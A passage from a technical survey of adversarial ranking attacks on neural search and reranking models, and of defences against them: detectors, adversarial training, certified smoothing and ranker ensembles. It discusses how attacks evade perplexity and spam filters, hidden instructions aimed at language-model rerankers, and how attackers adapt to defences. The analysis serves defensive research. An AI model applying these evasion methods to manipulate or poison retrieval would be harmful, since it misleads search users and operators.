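| Suffixes that hide a document | If outsiders can edit pages | If outsiders can edit pages; measure recall | If outsiders can edit pages | If outsiders can edit pages |
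| Prompt words and neutral control words | Yes, as a transfer test | Lower priority | Yes, at the start and end | Yes, at the start and end |
| Instructions in a passage | Lower priority | Lower priority | Yes, if the model follows instructions | Yes, in the format the system uses |
| Repeated runs with unedited passages | One rerun | One rerun | One rerun | Several, with passages in different orders |

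## Detecting manipulated passages

An operator who can't stop an attack from raising a passage's rank may still be able to find the passage and remove it. A detector scores each passage and flags those that cross a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of manipulated passages it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of genuine passages it flags. Changing the threshold to flag more passages raises both rates, so it is hard to judge a detector by either one alone.

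### Spam scores

Traditional spam filters look for pages stuffed with query words. Two 2022 studies, one by Liu, Kang and colleagues and the other by Wu and colleagues, tried a filter that relies mainly on tf-idf, which weights words by their frequency in a page and their rarity across the collection, much as BM25 does.

Liu, Kang and colleagues tested 50 passages for each attack. At a threshold of 0.20, the filter flagged 80 per cent of passages with an inserted query and 14 per cent of those with a PAT trigger. At 0.10, it flagged 98 and 86 per cent respectively. Wu and colleagues tested whole documents at thresholds between 0.080 and 0.050. The filter flagged 7.1 to 19.2 per cent of PRADA's documents, compared with 81.0 to 99.4 per cent of documents overwritten with repeated query words.

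Both papers conclude that their attack evades spam detection much better than keyword stuffing does. But neither gives the filter's false-alarm rate, so we can't tell which thresholds an operator could use. *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, a 2023 benchmark by the group behind IDEM, gives that rate for the implementation that Liu, Kang and colleagues released. The filter flagged 0.7 per cent of genuine MS MARCO passages at a threshold of 0.36, and 28.5 per cent at 0.16. The rate at 0.20 must lie between the two, and the rate at 0.10 must be above 28.5 per cent, so the filter's success against PAT at 0.10 has little practical value.

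Bigdeli and colleagues repeated the spam test in 2026 on 100 passages per attack. The filter flagged CRAFT's passages about as often as the originals, but it flagged EMPRA's and Attack-in-the-Chain's more often. They used thresholds from 0.40 to 0.70 and say that higher values would flag too many genuine passages. In the earlier papers, however, a higher threshold flags fewer passages. If the scores are on the same scale as in the 2023 benchmark, these thresholds are very lenient, since even 0.36 caught only 2.1 per cent of the benchmark's manipulated passages. CRAFT's sentences often repeat query words in slightly different forms, so a stricter threshold might catch more of them.

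### Perplexity, grammar and acceptability

Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of n tokens, it is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 45 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between 45 equally likely tokens. Because the formula averages over the whole text, a short trigger has a limited effect. If a passage has 60 tokens and a perplexity of 45, adding six tokens with a perplexity of 1,000 raises the passage's perplexity only to about 60, assuming the other tokens' probabilities stay the same. An operator could score short stretches of text separately, but running several checks on each passage would make false alarms more likely.

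Liu, Kang and colleagues found that perplexity didn't separate PAT's triggers well from real text, even without this dilution. When they compared triggers alone with whole passages, the two perplexity distributions overlapped considerably. The overlap was smaller for triggers built without the naturalness constraints.

Grammar checkers count errors instead. Using Grammarly, Liu, Kang and colleagues found 77 errors in the original passages, 98 after adding PAT's triggers and 132 after adding the queries. They call these averages, but 77 errors in a passage of about 58 words is implausible, so the figures are probably totals for a sample.

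An acceptability classifier estimates whether a text is well formed. The one in the 2023 benchmark is a RoBERTa model, a relative of BERT, trained on sentences that are marked as acceptable or unacceptable English. It had no examples of ranking attacks. Bigdeli and colleagues applied all three kinds of check to MS MARCO passages and report these averages:

| Text | Grammar errors | Perplexity | Acceptability (0–1) |
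|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2 | 45.1 | 0.8 |
| PRADA | 8.5 | 118.4 | 0.5 |
| Brittle-BERT | 5.6 | 135.3 | 0.2 |
| PAT | 3.4 | 54.7 | 0.5 |
| IDEM | 2.4 | 43.7 | 0.7 |
| EMPRA | 4.0 | 40.0 | 0.6 |
| Attack-in-the-Chain | 2.1 | 46.5 | 0.6 |
| CRAFT, weaker model | 2.2 | 44.8 | 0.7 |
| CRAFT, stronger model | 2.2 | 42.5 | 0.8 |

Passages from PRADA and Brittle-BERT differ clearly from the originals on every measure. Those from CRAFT with the stronger model match the originals on grammar and acceptability and have slightly lower perplexity. When Bigdeli and colleagues used acceptability as a pass-or-fail test, only 4 per cent of Brittle-BERT's passages passed. CRAFT with the stronger model had the highest pass rate of all the attacks, and EMPRA and Attack-in-the-Chain had much lower rates.

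### Human readers

Liu, Kang and colleagues asked three doctoral students in information science to judge 50 altered passages for each method. The students rated 70 per cent of PAT's passages as normal, compared with 10 per cent of those with an inserted query. Because the sample was only 50 passages, the true rate for PAT could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 83 per cent. The test included no unaltered passages, so it doesn't show how often the students would have suspected one.

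The students rated the inserted queries more fluent than PAT's triggers, at 4.78 against 4.35 on a scale from 1 to 5. Liu, Kang and colleagues explain that the queries stood out because they had little to do with the passages. This is consistent with the earlier result that PAT's triggers became much easier to notice when they no longer had to fit the passage.

Wu and colleagues' annotators judged 88 per cent of the original documents to be unaltered, compared with 85 per cent of those altered by PRADA and 6 per cent of those with repeated query words. The annotators could barely distinguish PRADA's documents from the originals, but the grammar checker later found almost four times as many errors in PRADA's passages as in the original passages. Length may explain part of the difference between these results, because about 15 changed words are easier to overlook in a long document than six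 are in a short passage.

The annotators agreed only moderately, with kappa scores of 0.49 for PRADA and 0.62 for PAT, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They were also looking for signs of tampering, unlike most search engine users.

### Detectors trained on attacks

The 2023 benchmark also tests classifiers trained on manipulated passages. Its researchers attacked MiniLM with PRADA, PAT and IDEM, and kept only the passages that rose in the ranking. This gave them about 144,000 manipulated passages for training and 10,065 for testing, each paired with its original. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to distinguish the manipulated passages from the originals. The table shows the percentage of passages each detector flagged. The RoBERTa detectors in the table read the passage without the query.

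| Detector | Genuine | PRADA | PAT | IDEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam score | 28.5 | 25.8 | 44.7 | 68.9 |
| Perplexity | 26.5 | 76.4 | 45.4 | 27.6 |
| Acceptability | 26.2 | 85.8 | 86.6 | 44.5 |
| RoBERTa trained on all three attacks | 1.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 93.6 |
| RoBERTa trained on PRADA | 0.1 | 99.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa trained on PAT | 0.2 | 11.6 | 99.9 | 0.2 |
| RoBERTa trained on IDEM | 2.6 | 2.2 | 11.7 | 96.1 |

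RoBERTa detected the attacks it had trained on very well, but missed almost all passages from most other attacks. It had apparently learned the traces of particular methods rather than features common to manipulated text. An operator who trains a detector on published attacks should therefore expect it to miss new ones, and should leave at least one attack out of training to measure this.

Perplexity flagged IDEM's sentences hardly more often than genuine passages. The spam score flagged PRADA's passages slightly less often than genuine ones, possibly because some of its synonyms replaced query words. The acceptability classifier generalised best to unfamiliar attacks. With a threshold chosen using only PAT's passages, it caught 84.9 per cent of PRADA's and 40.8 per cent of IDEM's. But it also flagged almost a quarter of genuine passages, which is far too many for most search systems.

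The researchers then put up to three manipulated passages into each query's list of 1,000 candidates and removed every passage that a detector flagged. Before filtering, the attacks lowered MiniLM's MRR@10 from 39.2 to 36.0. Removing the passages that RoBERTa flagged raised it to 38.4, but the perplexity filter lowered it to 27.3 and the spam filter to about 12. The spam filter removed an average of 0.74 relevant passages per query, and most queries have only one.

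Giving the detector the query also made the ranking worse. RoBERTa's accuracy on the candidate lists rose from 98.4 to 99.2 per cent, but MRR@10 fell to 34.5 because the detector discarded a larger number of relevant passages. The researchers think it had partly learned to detect relevance. The original passages in its training data ranked between 51st and 1,000th, so few were relevant, while the manipulated ones had been edited to look relevant. The detector could therefore mistake a relevant passage for a manipulated one. Adding relevant, unmanipulated passages to the training data might reduce this problem.

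### When manipulation is rare

In the benchmark's accuracy test, half of the passages are manipulated. In a real collection, the share is probably much smaller, and most flags can then be wrong even if the detector is good. If π is the share of passages that are manipulated, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose that 1,000 of MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages are manipulated, and that a detector catches 80 per cent of them with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It would flag 800 manipulated passages and about 88,000 genuine ones. Only 0.9 per cent of the flags would be correct, so a person checking them would look at about 110 genuine passages for each manipulated one.

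For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine passage in 11,000, a false-alarm rate of about 0.009 per cent. The best detector in the table has a rate of 1.6 per cent, even when tested on attacks it was trained to detect.

Running a second detector on the flagged passages would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. A second detector with the same two rates would leave 640 correct flags and about 880 false ones, so 42 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice, both detectors are likely to misclassify a passage with unusual wording, so the improvement would be smaller.

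Checking only the candidates for a query also reduces the number of false alarms. With three manipulated passages among 1,000 candidates, the RoBERTa detector trained on all three attacks would flag about 16 genuine passages and nearly all of the manipulated ones. About 15 per cent of its flags would be correct, so lowering a flagged passage's score might be safer than deleting it.

### Why fluent text passes perplexity filters

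A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, but language models generate text by choosing tokens to which they assign high probability. Since different language models are trained on similar text, text generated by one will usually have low perplexity under another. Adding such text to a passage can even lower the passage's perplexity, as it does with CRAFT and EMPRA. Operators could also flag unusually low perplexity, but that would penalise honest authors who edit their pages with a language model.

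In *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a perplexity filter was much less effective against more fluent poisoned documents in retrieval-augmented generation. The filter removed at least 99.6 per cent of the documents from two attacks that use HotFlip. A third attack, AdvDecoding, uses a language model to propose tokens and considers naturalness when choosing between them. Against this attack, the filter's success rate was 54.8 per cent on Natural Questions and 21.0 per cent on MS MARCO.

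A passage can have low perplexity and still make no sense. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes nonsensical passages that are hard to detect by perplexity because they follow the patterns of natural text more closely than passages from earlier attacks do.

A language model can also judge the meaning of a text. In *GEO-Bench*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-14B whether product descriptions contained material meant to influence a ranking system. The descriptions came from 15 methods for raising a product's position in lists of up to ten, including ordinary rewriting in a more persuasive style. They set the model's threshold so that it flagged 6 per cent of original descriptions. A keyword filter with 78 promotional words and phrases flagged the same share.

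In the table, a rank gain of 1 would mean that every product moved from last place to first. The perplexity ratio is the edited description's perplexity divided by the original's. The last two columns show the average gain that remains after every flagged edit is reverted. TAP is a search in which a language model proposes additions and the ranker's responses guide the next attempt.

| Method | Rank gain | Perplexity ratio | Flagged by judge (%) | Gain after judge | Gain after judge and keyword filter |
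|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 4.32 | 100 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| TAP, Llama-8B writer | 0.179 | 0.77 | 60 | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| TAP, Qwen-14B writer | 0.177 | 0.75 | 22 | 0.136 | 0.081 |
| Rewriting in several styles | 0.125 | 0.43 | 31 | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Adding statistics | 0.090 | 0.83 | 74 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Authoritative style | 0.083 | 0.86 | 10 | 0.078 | 0.043 |

StealthRank was the easiest of these to detect, despite being designed to avoid attention. The other methods all lowered perplexity, so a perplexity filter would let most of their edits through.

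The remaining gain is a useful measure because a detector may mainly catch edits that didn't work. The judge flagged 31 per cent of the descriptions rewritten in several styles. Flagging the same share at random would have cut the average gain to about 0.086, but it fell only to 0.108 because the judge had mostly caught rewrites that weren't promoting their product.

Detection also depends on the kind of text. Nimase and colleagues set a threshold to flag 5 per cent of the originals in four datasets, but it flagged 13 of the 30 original product descriptions (43 per cent) in the fifth. Product descriptions are usually promotional even when unaltered, so the judge may behave differently on encyclopaedic passages. None of the attackers adapted their text to the judge, but an attacker who can run a similar judge could discard every edit it flags.

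### Checks at query time

Once a query arrives, the operator can examine which words caused a passage to rank highly. Kim and colleagues' method, GMTP, does this for dense retrievers. It calculates the gradient of the similarity score with respect to each token's embedding and selects up to ten tokens with the largest gradients. It then masks these tokens one at a time and uses BERT to estimate the probability of each original token. If the average probability of the five least likely tokens is below a threshold, GMTP removes the passage. The threshold is a tenth of the average for 1,000 relevant training passages, so GMTP needs no examples of attacks.

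This avoids the dilution that weakens ordinary perplexity. With the DPR retriever, GMTP removed at least 99.9 per cent of the poisoned documents from all three attacks, although two of the attacks used only five documents each. It also removed useful documents. On MS MARCO without any attack, GMTP lowered NDCG@10 from 17.1 to 11.4 in two of the three comparisons and to 13.2 in the third, whereas AdvDecoding alone lowered it only to 16.4. GMTP detects tokens that are improbable in their context, so fluent sentences like the one from CRAFT, which appeared later, could be harder to detect.

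Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, instead test whether a passage's score is stable. They score each query and passage several times, randomly hiding some tokens or switching off parts of the encoder. Each time, they calculate the gradient g of the score for a small, fixed set of the retriever's parameters. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the consistency of these gradients is

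‖average of g‖ / √(average of ‖g‖²)

ProGRank lowers the scores of passages whose gradients are inconsistent across runs, especially passages near the top of the ranking. The consistency is 1 if two runs both give the gradient (2, 0), and 0.71 if one gives (2, 0) and the other (0, 2). ProGRank adds a second penalty for runs that differ greatly from the average. It does not change the text or the retriever's parameters.

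ProGRank is based on the idea that an optimised passage may depend on a few tokens, so its match with the query weakens when some are missing. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, it reduced the rate at which poisoned passages reached the top 50 to around 30 per cent. Yin, Qi and Cheng don't claim that every poisoned passage has this weakness. One that matches the query in several ways could pass, and ProGRank could penalise a genuine passage that contains one crucial name.

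An operator could try a simpler test on any ranker by removing each sentence in turn and ranking the passage again. A large drop in rank would identify the sentence responsible for the passage's position. Many genuine passages also depend on the one sentence that contains the answer, so someone would still have to check whether the sentence is useful.

### Checks on a document's history

All these detectors examine only the current text, but a search operator may have earlier versions of a page. A small edit followed by a large rise in rank is more suspicious than the same wording on a page that has not changed for years.

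History could also raise the base rate by narrowing the set of passages to check. Suppose that 88,000 of the 8.8 million passages changed in the past month, including all 1,000 manipulated ones. Applied only to the changed passages, the detector with an 80 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would flag 800 manipulated passages and 870 genuine ones. Almost half of the flags would be correct, compared with 0.9 per cent for the whole collection.

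The calculation assumes the attacker recently edited existing passages. Corpus poisoning adds new passages, which have no earlier version, and the owner of a new site can include the manipulation from the start. Honest authors also revise their pages. A page's history can therefore help an operator decide which passages to check first, but someone still has to judge whether the edit made the passage more useful.

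## Making the ranker harder to manipulate

Detectors remove manipulated passages but leave the ranker as easy to manipulate as before. An operator can also change the ranker so that a small edit changes a passage's rank less. Most methods either train the ranker on attacked passages or average its scores over many altered copies of each passage. With averaging, the operator can sometimes prove that no edit within a stated limit will bring a passage into the top results, a guarantee called a certificate.

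### Training on attacked passages

Adversarial training adds attacked passages to the training data and labels them the same as the originals. For example, if swapping in a few synonyms lifts an irrelevant passage into the top ten, the edited version is still labelled irrelevant, and the ranker learns to score it lower. The usual drawback is that the ranker then ranks unaltered text less accurately.

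In *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) divide a ranker's errors under attack into two kinds. Natural errors are passages in the wrong position before any edit, and boundary errors are passages in the right position that an allowed edit could move. Boundary errors are hard to count because most passages have no label, so nobody knows their right position. The researchers prove that the share of boundary errors can't exceed the share of passages that an allowed edit could move, whether or not they start in the right position. Estimating the second share requires no labels, so the ranker can also learn from unlabelled passages.

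Their method, PIAT, minimises

L = λL_nat + (1 − λ)L_adv

L_nat is an ordinary ranking loss on clean, labelled passages. L_adv penalises any difference between the ranker's order for a list of clean passages and its order after an attack has edited some of them. The weight λ sets the balance between the two losses.

The researchers tried three versions of L_adv. The first treats the scores before and after the attack as two probability distributions and measures the difference between them (the KL divergence). They point out that it reacts too mildly when one passage jumps from last place to first and the others each slip by one, although this is exactly what an attacker wants. The other two versions adapt ListNet and ListMLE, which are existing losses for whole lists. With exponentials, the ListMLE version for one query is

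L_adv = −Σⱼ log [exp(sⱼ) / (exp(sⱼ) + exp(sⱼ₊₁) + … + exp(s_N))]

where sⱼ is the score after the attack of the passage that ranked j-th before it. Suppose three passages score 3, 2 and 1. If the attack changes nothing, the loss is 0.72. If it raises the last passage's score to 4, the loss is 3.53.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues used PRADA to attack ten passages for each of 100,000 training queries, with up to 20 synonyms per passage. They then tested the rankers on 1,000 other queries, with nine attacked passages in each list of 100. The table shows the results for BERT with λ = 0.5.

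| Training | MRR@10, clean | MRR@10, attacked | Attacked passages that rose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.3 | 32.3 | 92.1 |
| Random synonyms added | 37.1 | 33.2 | 63.2 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 37.4 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| PIAT, KL divergence | 38.6 | 36.9 | 41.2 |
| PIAT, ListNet | 38.9 | 37.3 | 36.1 |
| PIAT, ListMLE | 39.1 | 37.1 | 38.3 |

Ordinary adversarial training lowered the ranker's score by 0.9 points on clean text and raised it by 2.3 points under attack, while PIAT improved both scores. The tradeoff between clean quality and robustness reappeared when the researchers varied λ between 0.2 and 0.8. High values made the ranker much less robust for a marginal gain on clean text, while low values noticeably reduced clean quality and added little robustness.

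Liu, Zhang and colleagues credit the improvement on clean text partly to the unlabelled passages. They don't test PIAT's loss with random synonyms in place of PRADA's, so we can't tell how much of the benefit requires an attack during training. The last column also includes many small movements. When the researchers gave BM25 the passages edited to fool BERT, 56.4 per cent of them rose in BM25's ranking too. All nine edited passages are in the same list, so one can rise because another fell.

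The researchers don't describe the attacker in this test adapting to the defence. They used PRADA for both training and testing, but don't make clear whether they computed new edits for each hardened ranker or reused edits computed for the original. They acknowledge that they considered only synonym attacks and leave unfamiliar attacks to future work.

### Averaging over altered copies

Adversarial training gives no assurance about attacks missing from the training data, whereas a robustness certificate gives assurance about every edit of a stated kind. Certificates usually come from randomised smoothing, which researchers first developed for classifiers.

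Suppose a ranker makes a thousand copies of each passage, replaces the words in each copy with random synonyms, and averages the copies' scores. If an attacker edits the passage, the random replacements overwrite much of the edit. Many of the resulting copies could equally have come from the original passage, and identical copies get identical scores, so the attacker can change the average only through the remaining copies.

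Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, applied this idea to ranking. Their method, CertDR, certifies the top K results for a query if no passage from below can enter them, even if an attacker replaces every word with a synonym from a fixed list. Each word has its own set of random replacements, and all the sets are the same size. When an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the two words' sets still overlap. If o₁, o₂, …, o_M are the smallest possible overlaps for the passage's M words, then

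average after the attack ≤ average before + 1 − (o₁ × o₂ × … × o_M)

All scores lie between 0 and 1. CertDR certifies the list if the gap between the scores of the passages in places K and K + 1 is larger than the greatest increase that this bound allows for any lower-ranked passage. The gap has to be wide, because even in a passage of 58 words with an overlap of 99 per cent for each word, the product of the overlaps is 0.56, so the attacker could raise the score by up to 0.44.

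Few ranked lists have gaps wide enough to certify. On 200 MS MARCO passage queries, CertDR certified BERT's first result for 14.0 per cent of queries, its top four for 7.5 per cent, its top five for 15.0 per cent, its top ten for 9.5 per cent and its top 20 for 3.0 per cent. The rate can rise or fall as more results are included because each certificate depends on the gap between two neighbouring results.

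Smoothing also made the ranking worse. BERT's MRR@10 on MS MARCO documents fell from 44.3 to 36.4, or to 22.6 if the ranker hadn't trained on altered copies. Certification used 1,000 copies of a passage, and the researchers still had to allow for a sampling error of 0.086.

Wu and colleagues also attacked the smoothed ranker with PRADA. They report that the attack's success rate fell from 91.4 to 57.4 per cent on passages and from 96.7 to 40.0 per cent on documents. But the lower figures count only queries with a certificate (30 of 200 for passages and six of 200 for documents), while the higher figures count all 200. Training on random synonyms reduced the rates to 64.6 and 57.0 per cent over all queries, so the comparison doesn't show that CertDR works better than this training. The successful attacks don't contradict the certificates, because a passage can rise in the ranking without entering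 the top K.

Even an attacker who knows everything about CertDR can't break a certificate with synonyms from the list, apart from a small chance of sampling error. The certificate doesn't apply if the attacker uses any other word.

### Masking words instead of replacing them

*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the fixed list by hiding words. BERT was pre-trained to predict hidden words, so it can handle text with gaps. The method makes copies of a passage of T words, keeping k random words in each copy and replacing the rest with BERT's mask token. The ranker then averages its scores over the copies.

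The attacker may change any R words into any other words. If a copy hides all R of them, it is identical to the corresponding copy of the original. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the share of copies that keep at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k)

The average score can therefore rise by at most βΔ, where β is the edited passage's average score on the copies that keep a changed word.

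If a passage has five words, each copy keeps two of them, and the attacker can change one word, then four of the ten possible copies keep the changed word, so Δ = 0.4. If every copy of the original scores 0.3 and the edit raises those four copies to 0.9, the average rises by 0.24, from 0.3 to (6 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.54. The bound allows a rise of up to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If the K-th passage leads the original by more than 0.36, the edited passage can't enter the top K.

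The published theorem also multiplies the bound by 1/C(T, k). The proof doesn't justify this, because Δ already accounts for the probability of each mask. In the example, the published bound would be 0.036, far below the actual rise of 0.24.

β is also a problem because the defender doesn't know which words the attacker will choose. The published algorithm therefore estimates β from copies of the unedited passage. In the example, that gives 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which is still too low. Setting β to its maximum of 1 is safe. Liu, Chen and colleagues note that earlier work on images did this, and present their estimate as an improvement because it gives a tighter bound.

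With β = 1, the K-th passage must lead by more than Δ. The table shows Δ for a passage of 60 words.

| Words masked | 1 word changed | 3 words changed (5%) | 18 words changed (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.90 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues report certifying more than 20 per cent of candidates in the top ten against changes to as much as 30 per cent of the text. They also report a top-10 certificate for 58 per cent of queries, compared with 9.5 per cent for CertDR. Under the safe bound, certifying the top ten against a 30 per cent edit would require the tenth passage to lead the eleventh by 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with nine-tenths of the words masked. Many queries probably don't have a gap that large. The experiments may have used a different calculation from the printed one, but the rates shouldn't count as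 proven until someone recomputes them with a valid bound. The comparison with CertDR is also uneven, since CertDR allows every word to change, but only to a listed synonym.

### RobustMask under attack

A ranker can resist attacks in practice even if its certificates are faulty. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran four attacks on TREC 2019 and compared RobustMask with two kinds of adversarial training. One used PAT's triggers, and the other, called PGD, perturbed the word embeddings directly. The table gives each attack's success rate at the top-10 boundary, in per cent. Liu, Chen and colleagues label these figures as defence success but discuss them as attack success.

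| Ranker | Query insertion | Semantic collisions | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 92.9 | 51.2 | 29.3 | 78.6 |
| Trained on PAT's triggers | 57.1 | 43.9 | 26.8 | 31.0 |
| Trained with PGD | 73.8 | 75.6 | 31.7 | 38.1 |
| RobustMask, 30% masked | 64.3 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 38.1 |
| RobustMask, 60% masked | 33.3 | 22.0 | 14.6 | 33.3 |
| RobustMask, 90% masked | 11.9 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 23.8 |

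These figures all match multiples of 1/41 or 1/42, so each test seems to cover only about 42 passages, and one passage accounts for 2.4 percentage points. The drop for query insertion, from 92.9 to 11.9 per cent, is far too large to be due to chance. Training on PAT's triggers stopped only about one additional PAT attack, but it helped much more against PRADA and query insertion. PGD made semantic collisions more successful.

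The effect of this protection on ranking quality is less clear. On MS MARCO, MRR@10 fell only from 34.3 to 34.0 with 30 per cent masking and to 34.1 with 60 per cent. However, these figures seem to come from rankers trained on masked text but tested on complete passages, without the averaging that provides the defence. For the averaged ranker, the researchers report a small decline in most cases on TREC 2019, but they give no exact clean scores for 90 per cent masking, the setting that resisted attacks best.

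The researchers averaged over 50, 100 or 200 copies and found little difference in quality. Even with 50, reranking 1,000 candidates takes 50,000 runs of the model instead of 1,000. They describe the overhead as low but publish no timings. They also compared masking rates only on TREC 2019, because the larger MS MARCO set would have taken too long. Certification requires many more copies than ranking does.

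Liu, Chen and colleagues took their attacks from earlier work and don't describe an attacker who knew about the masking.

### What the certificates leave out

Both certificates compare the original and edited passages position by position, so they cover replaced words but not inserted ones. If an attacker puts six words at the front of a 60-word passage, every later word moves six places and almost every position counts as changed. In its tests, RobustMask puts triggers at the front, cuts an equal length of text from the end and treats the result as word replacement, but the remaining words still move, so almost every position still counts as changed. Neither certificate covers the sentences added by IDEM, EMPRA and CRAFT, which worked far better than PRADA's synonyms.

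A certificate also gives no guarantee about edits beyond its limit. If it covers changes to three words, changing a fourth might have no effect or might move the passage to first place.

Even within the limit, a top-10 certificate doesn't stop the tenth passage from moving to first, and it doesn't cover new passages that an attacker adds to the collection. On a wiki, an attacker could also edit a passage in the top ten to push it out. But the certificate holds even if the owners of several lower-ranked passages edit them at once, because each edited passage still scores below the unedited passage in tenth place.

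### Combining different rankers

Edits that exploit one ranker's quirks often fail on another, so an operator could combine several rankers. Suppose two rankers both put a passage in 900th place, and an edit moves it to fifth under the first ranker only. If the operator sorts passages by the better of their two ranks, the attack succeeds. Sorting by the average rank gives the passage an average of 452.5, and sorting by the worse rank leaves it at 900. Sorting by the worse rank forces the attacker to find an edit that works on both rankers, but it also pushes down any relevant passage that either ranker places low.

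How much a second ranker helps depends on how well attacks transfer to it. HotFlip's triggers lost 92 per cent of their gain between a surrogate and MiniLM, so a second ranker would probably stop most of them. CRAFT worked almost as well on other cross-encoders as on MiniLM, so adding one of those would help little. Adding BM25 would not stop query insertion, which raises a passage's BM25 score directly. BM25 also doesn't resist synonym substitution especially well. In tests by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, PRADA's edits lowered BM25's MRR@10 by 13 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for undefended BERT, and BM25 was a much worse ranker to begin with.

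Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* that different rankers have different weaknesses. Neural rankers were less robust than older ones in most of their tests, but pre-trained rankers such as BERT were the most consistent from query to query. The early neural rankers DSSM, Duet and Conv-KNRM were robust to altered queries. These differences are a reason to try combining rankers, but the study tested each ranker separately, so it doesn't show whether a combination would resist attack. An attacker who knows that the operator combines rankers could train a surrogate on the combined result list, using no more queries than it takes to copy a single ranker.

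### Language-model rerankers

For language-model rerankers, there is more evidence about the choice of model than about added defences. Yin and colleagues found that instructions hidden in passages usually failed on Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model, so switching to this type of model might protect a system from such attacks. But they used fixed wording from an earlier study and didn't adapt it to Flan-T5.

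Scoring each passage in a separate prompt might also help, because the model no longer chooses between passages. Yin and colleagues left this format out since the attacks they reproduced target comparisons. Separate scoring doesn't stop every attack, because monoT5 scores one passage at a time and inserting a single word still moved passages many places in its ranking.

### Attackers who know the defence

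An attack on a defended ranker can fail because the ranker resists it or because the attacker prepared for a different ranker. The second cause alone can greatly reduce an attack's success. In tests by Chen, He and colleagues on MiniLM with no defence, PAT's top-50 rate was 20.1 per cent when the surrogate had learned from MiniLM's rankings and 0.7 per cent when it hadn't. A useless defence installed between the two tests would have seemed to stop more than 96 per cent of the successful attacks.

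Hardening a ranker changes how it scores passages, so edits computed for the old version can stop working even if the new one is just as easy to fool. Liu, Chen and colleagues warn that defences without a proof often fail against attackers who adapt. A tester should therefore let the attacker start again against the hardened ranker. After adversarial training, this means training a new surrogate on the new result lists, recomputing the edits and including attack methods missing from the training data, such as adding sentences. Query limits may slow down an outsider repeating these steps, but they don't make the ranker more robust.

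An attacker can respond to masking by looking for edits that raise the average score over many masked copies, instead of the score of the complete passage. Repetition may also help. If each copy keeps six of 60 words, a word that occurs once survives in 10 per cent of copies, while a word that occurs five times survives at least once in 42 per cent. An attack designed for the complete passage is not designed to exploit this, so testing with it may underestimate how vulnerable the masked ranker is.

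The attacker should get the same number of queries and attempts against the original and hardened rankers, on the same passages. If the adapted attack still fails but query insertion works, the search for edits was probably too weak to test the defence well.

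## From test results to the integrity of real search engines

In most experiments so far, researchers edit one or a few passages in a fixed list, and a single ranker sorts the list again. A commercial search engine discards many pages before ranking, combines the ranker's output with other information and retrains its models. Meanwhile, other publishers edit their own pages. An edit that lifts a passage into MiniLM's top ten might therefore not change its position in a commercial engine.

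### What a deployed engine adds

Search companies rarely explain how they rank pages, but an antitrust case forced Google to explain some of it. In United States v. Google, the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) used testimony and internal documents to decide which data Google must share with competitors.

Google crawls trillions of pages and gives each one a score. It tries to keep spam-filled pages and others without value to users out of its index. It also removes duplicates, which helps cut a trillion links to about 100 billion that it considers for indexing. A page that isn't in the index will probably never appear in the results, whatever trigger it contains.

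For the remaining pages, Google combines many signals into a final score. The top-level signals include a page's quality, its popularity and the output of neural models. One input to the quality signal is PageRank, which depends on how many important pages link to a page. Two exhibits suggest that popularity depends partly on links and on visits recorded by the Chrome browser. Editing a page's text changes neither its links nor its past visits. If text relevance made up a fifth of the final score, for example, raising it from 0.2 to 0.9 would add only 0.14 to the total. The page would then overtake competitors that had been less than 0.14 ahead, but no others.

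Google also uses clicks to rank pages. Its Navboost system aggregates 13 months of queries and clicks, and Google records whether users return quickly from a page to the results. A page promoted by an attack could therefore fall in the rankings again if it disappoints users.

Google does use neural ranking. RankEmbed and its successor RankEmbedBERT match pages to queries by meaning, and they learn from search logs and human raters' scores. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, testified that RankEmbedBERT had a very strong impact, particularly on rare queries. The court's opinion doesn't give the model's weight in the final score, so we can't calculate how far a successful attack on it would raise a page. Google also retrains the model on fresh data, so an attacker's surrogate would gradually become outdated.

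Google also argued in court that competitors could use its click and query data to train a language model that mimics its ranking. The court called this concern overstated, partly because Google's expert claimed only that competitors could improve their systems, not match Google's. An attacker who sees only result lists has much less data than the court ordered Google to share. But the attacker also needs less data, since PAT's triggers transferred to MiniLM from a surrogate that only loosely imitated it. So the court's view doesn't show that a surrogate attack on Google would fail.

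### An attack on live image search

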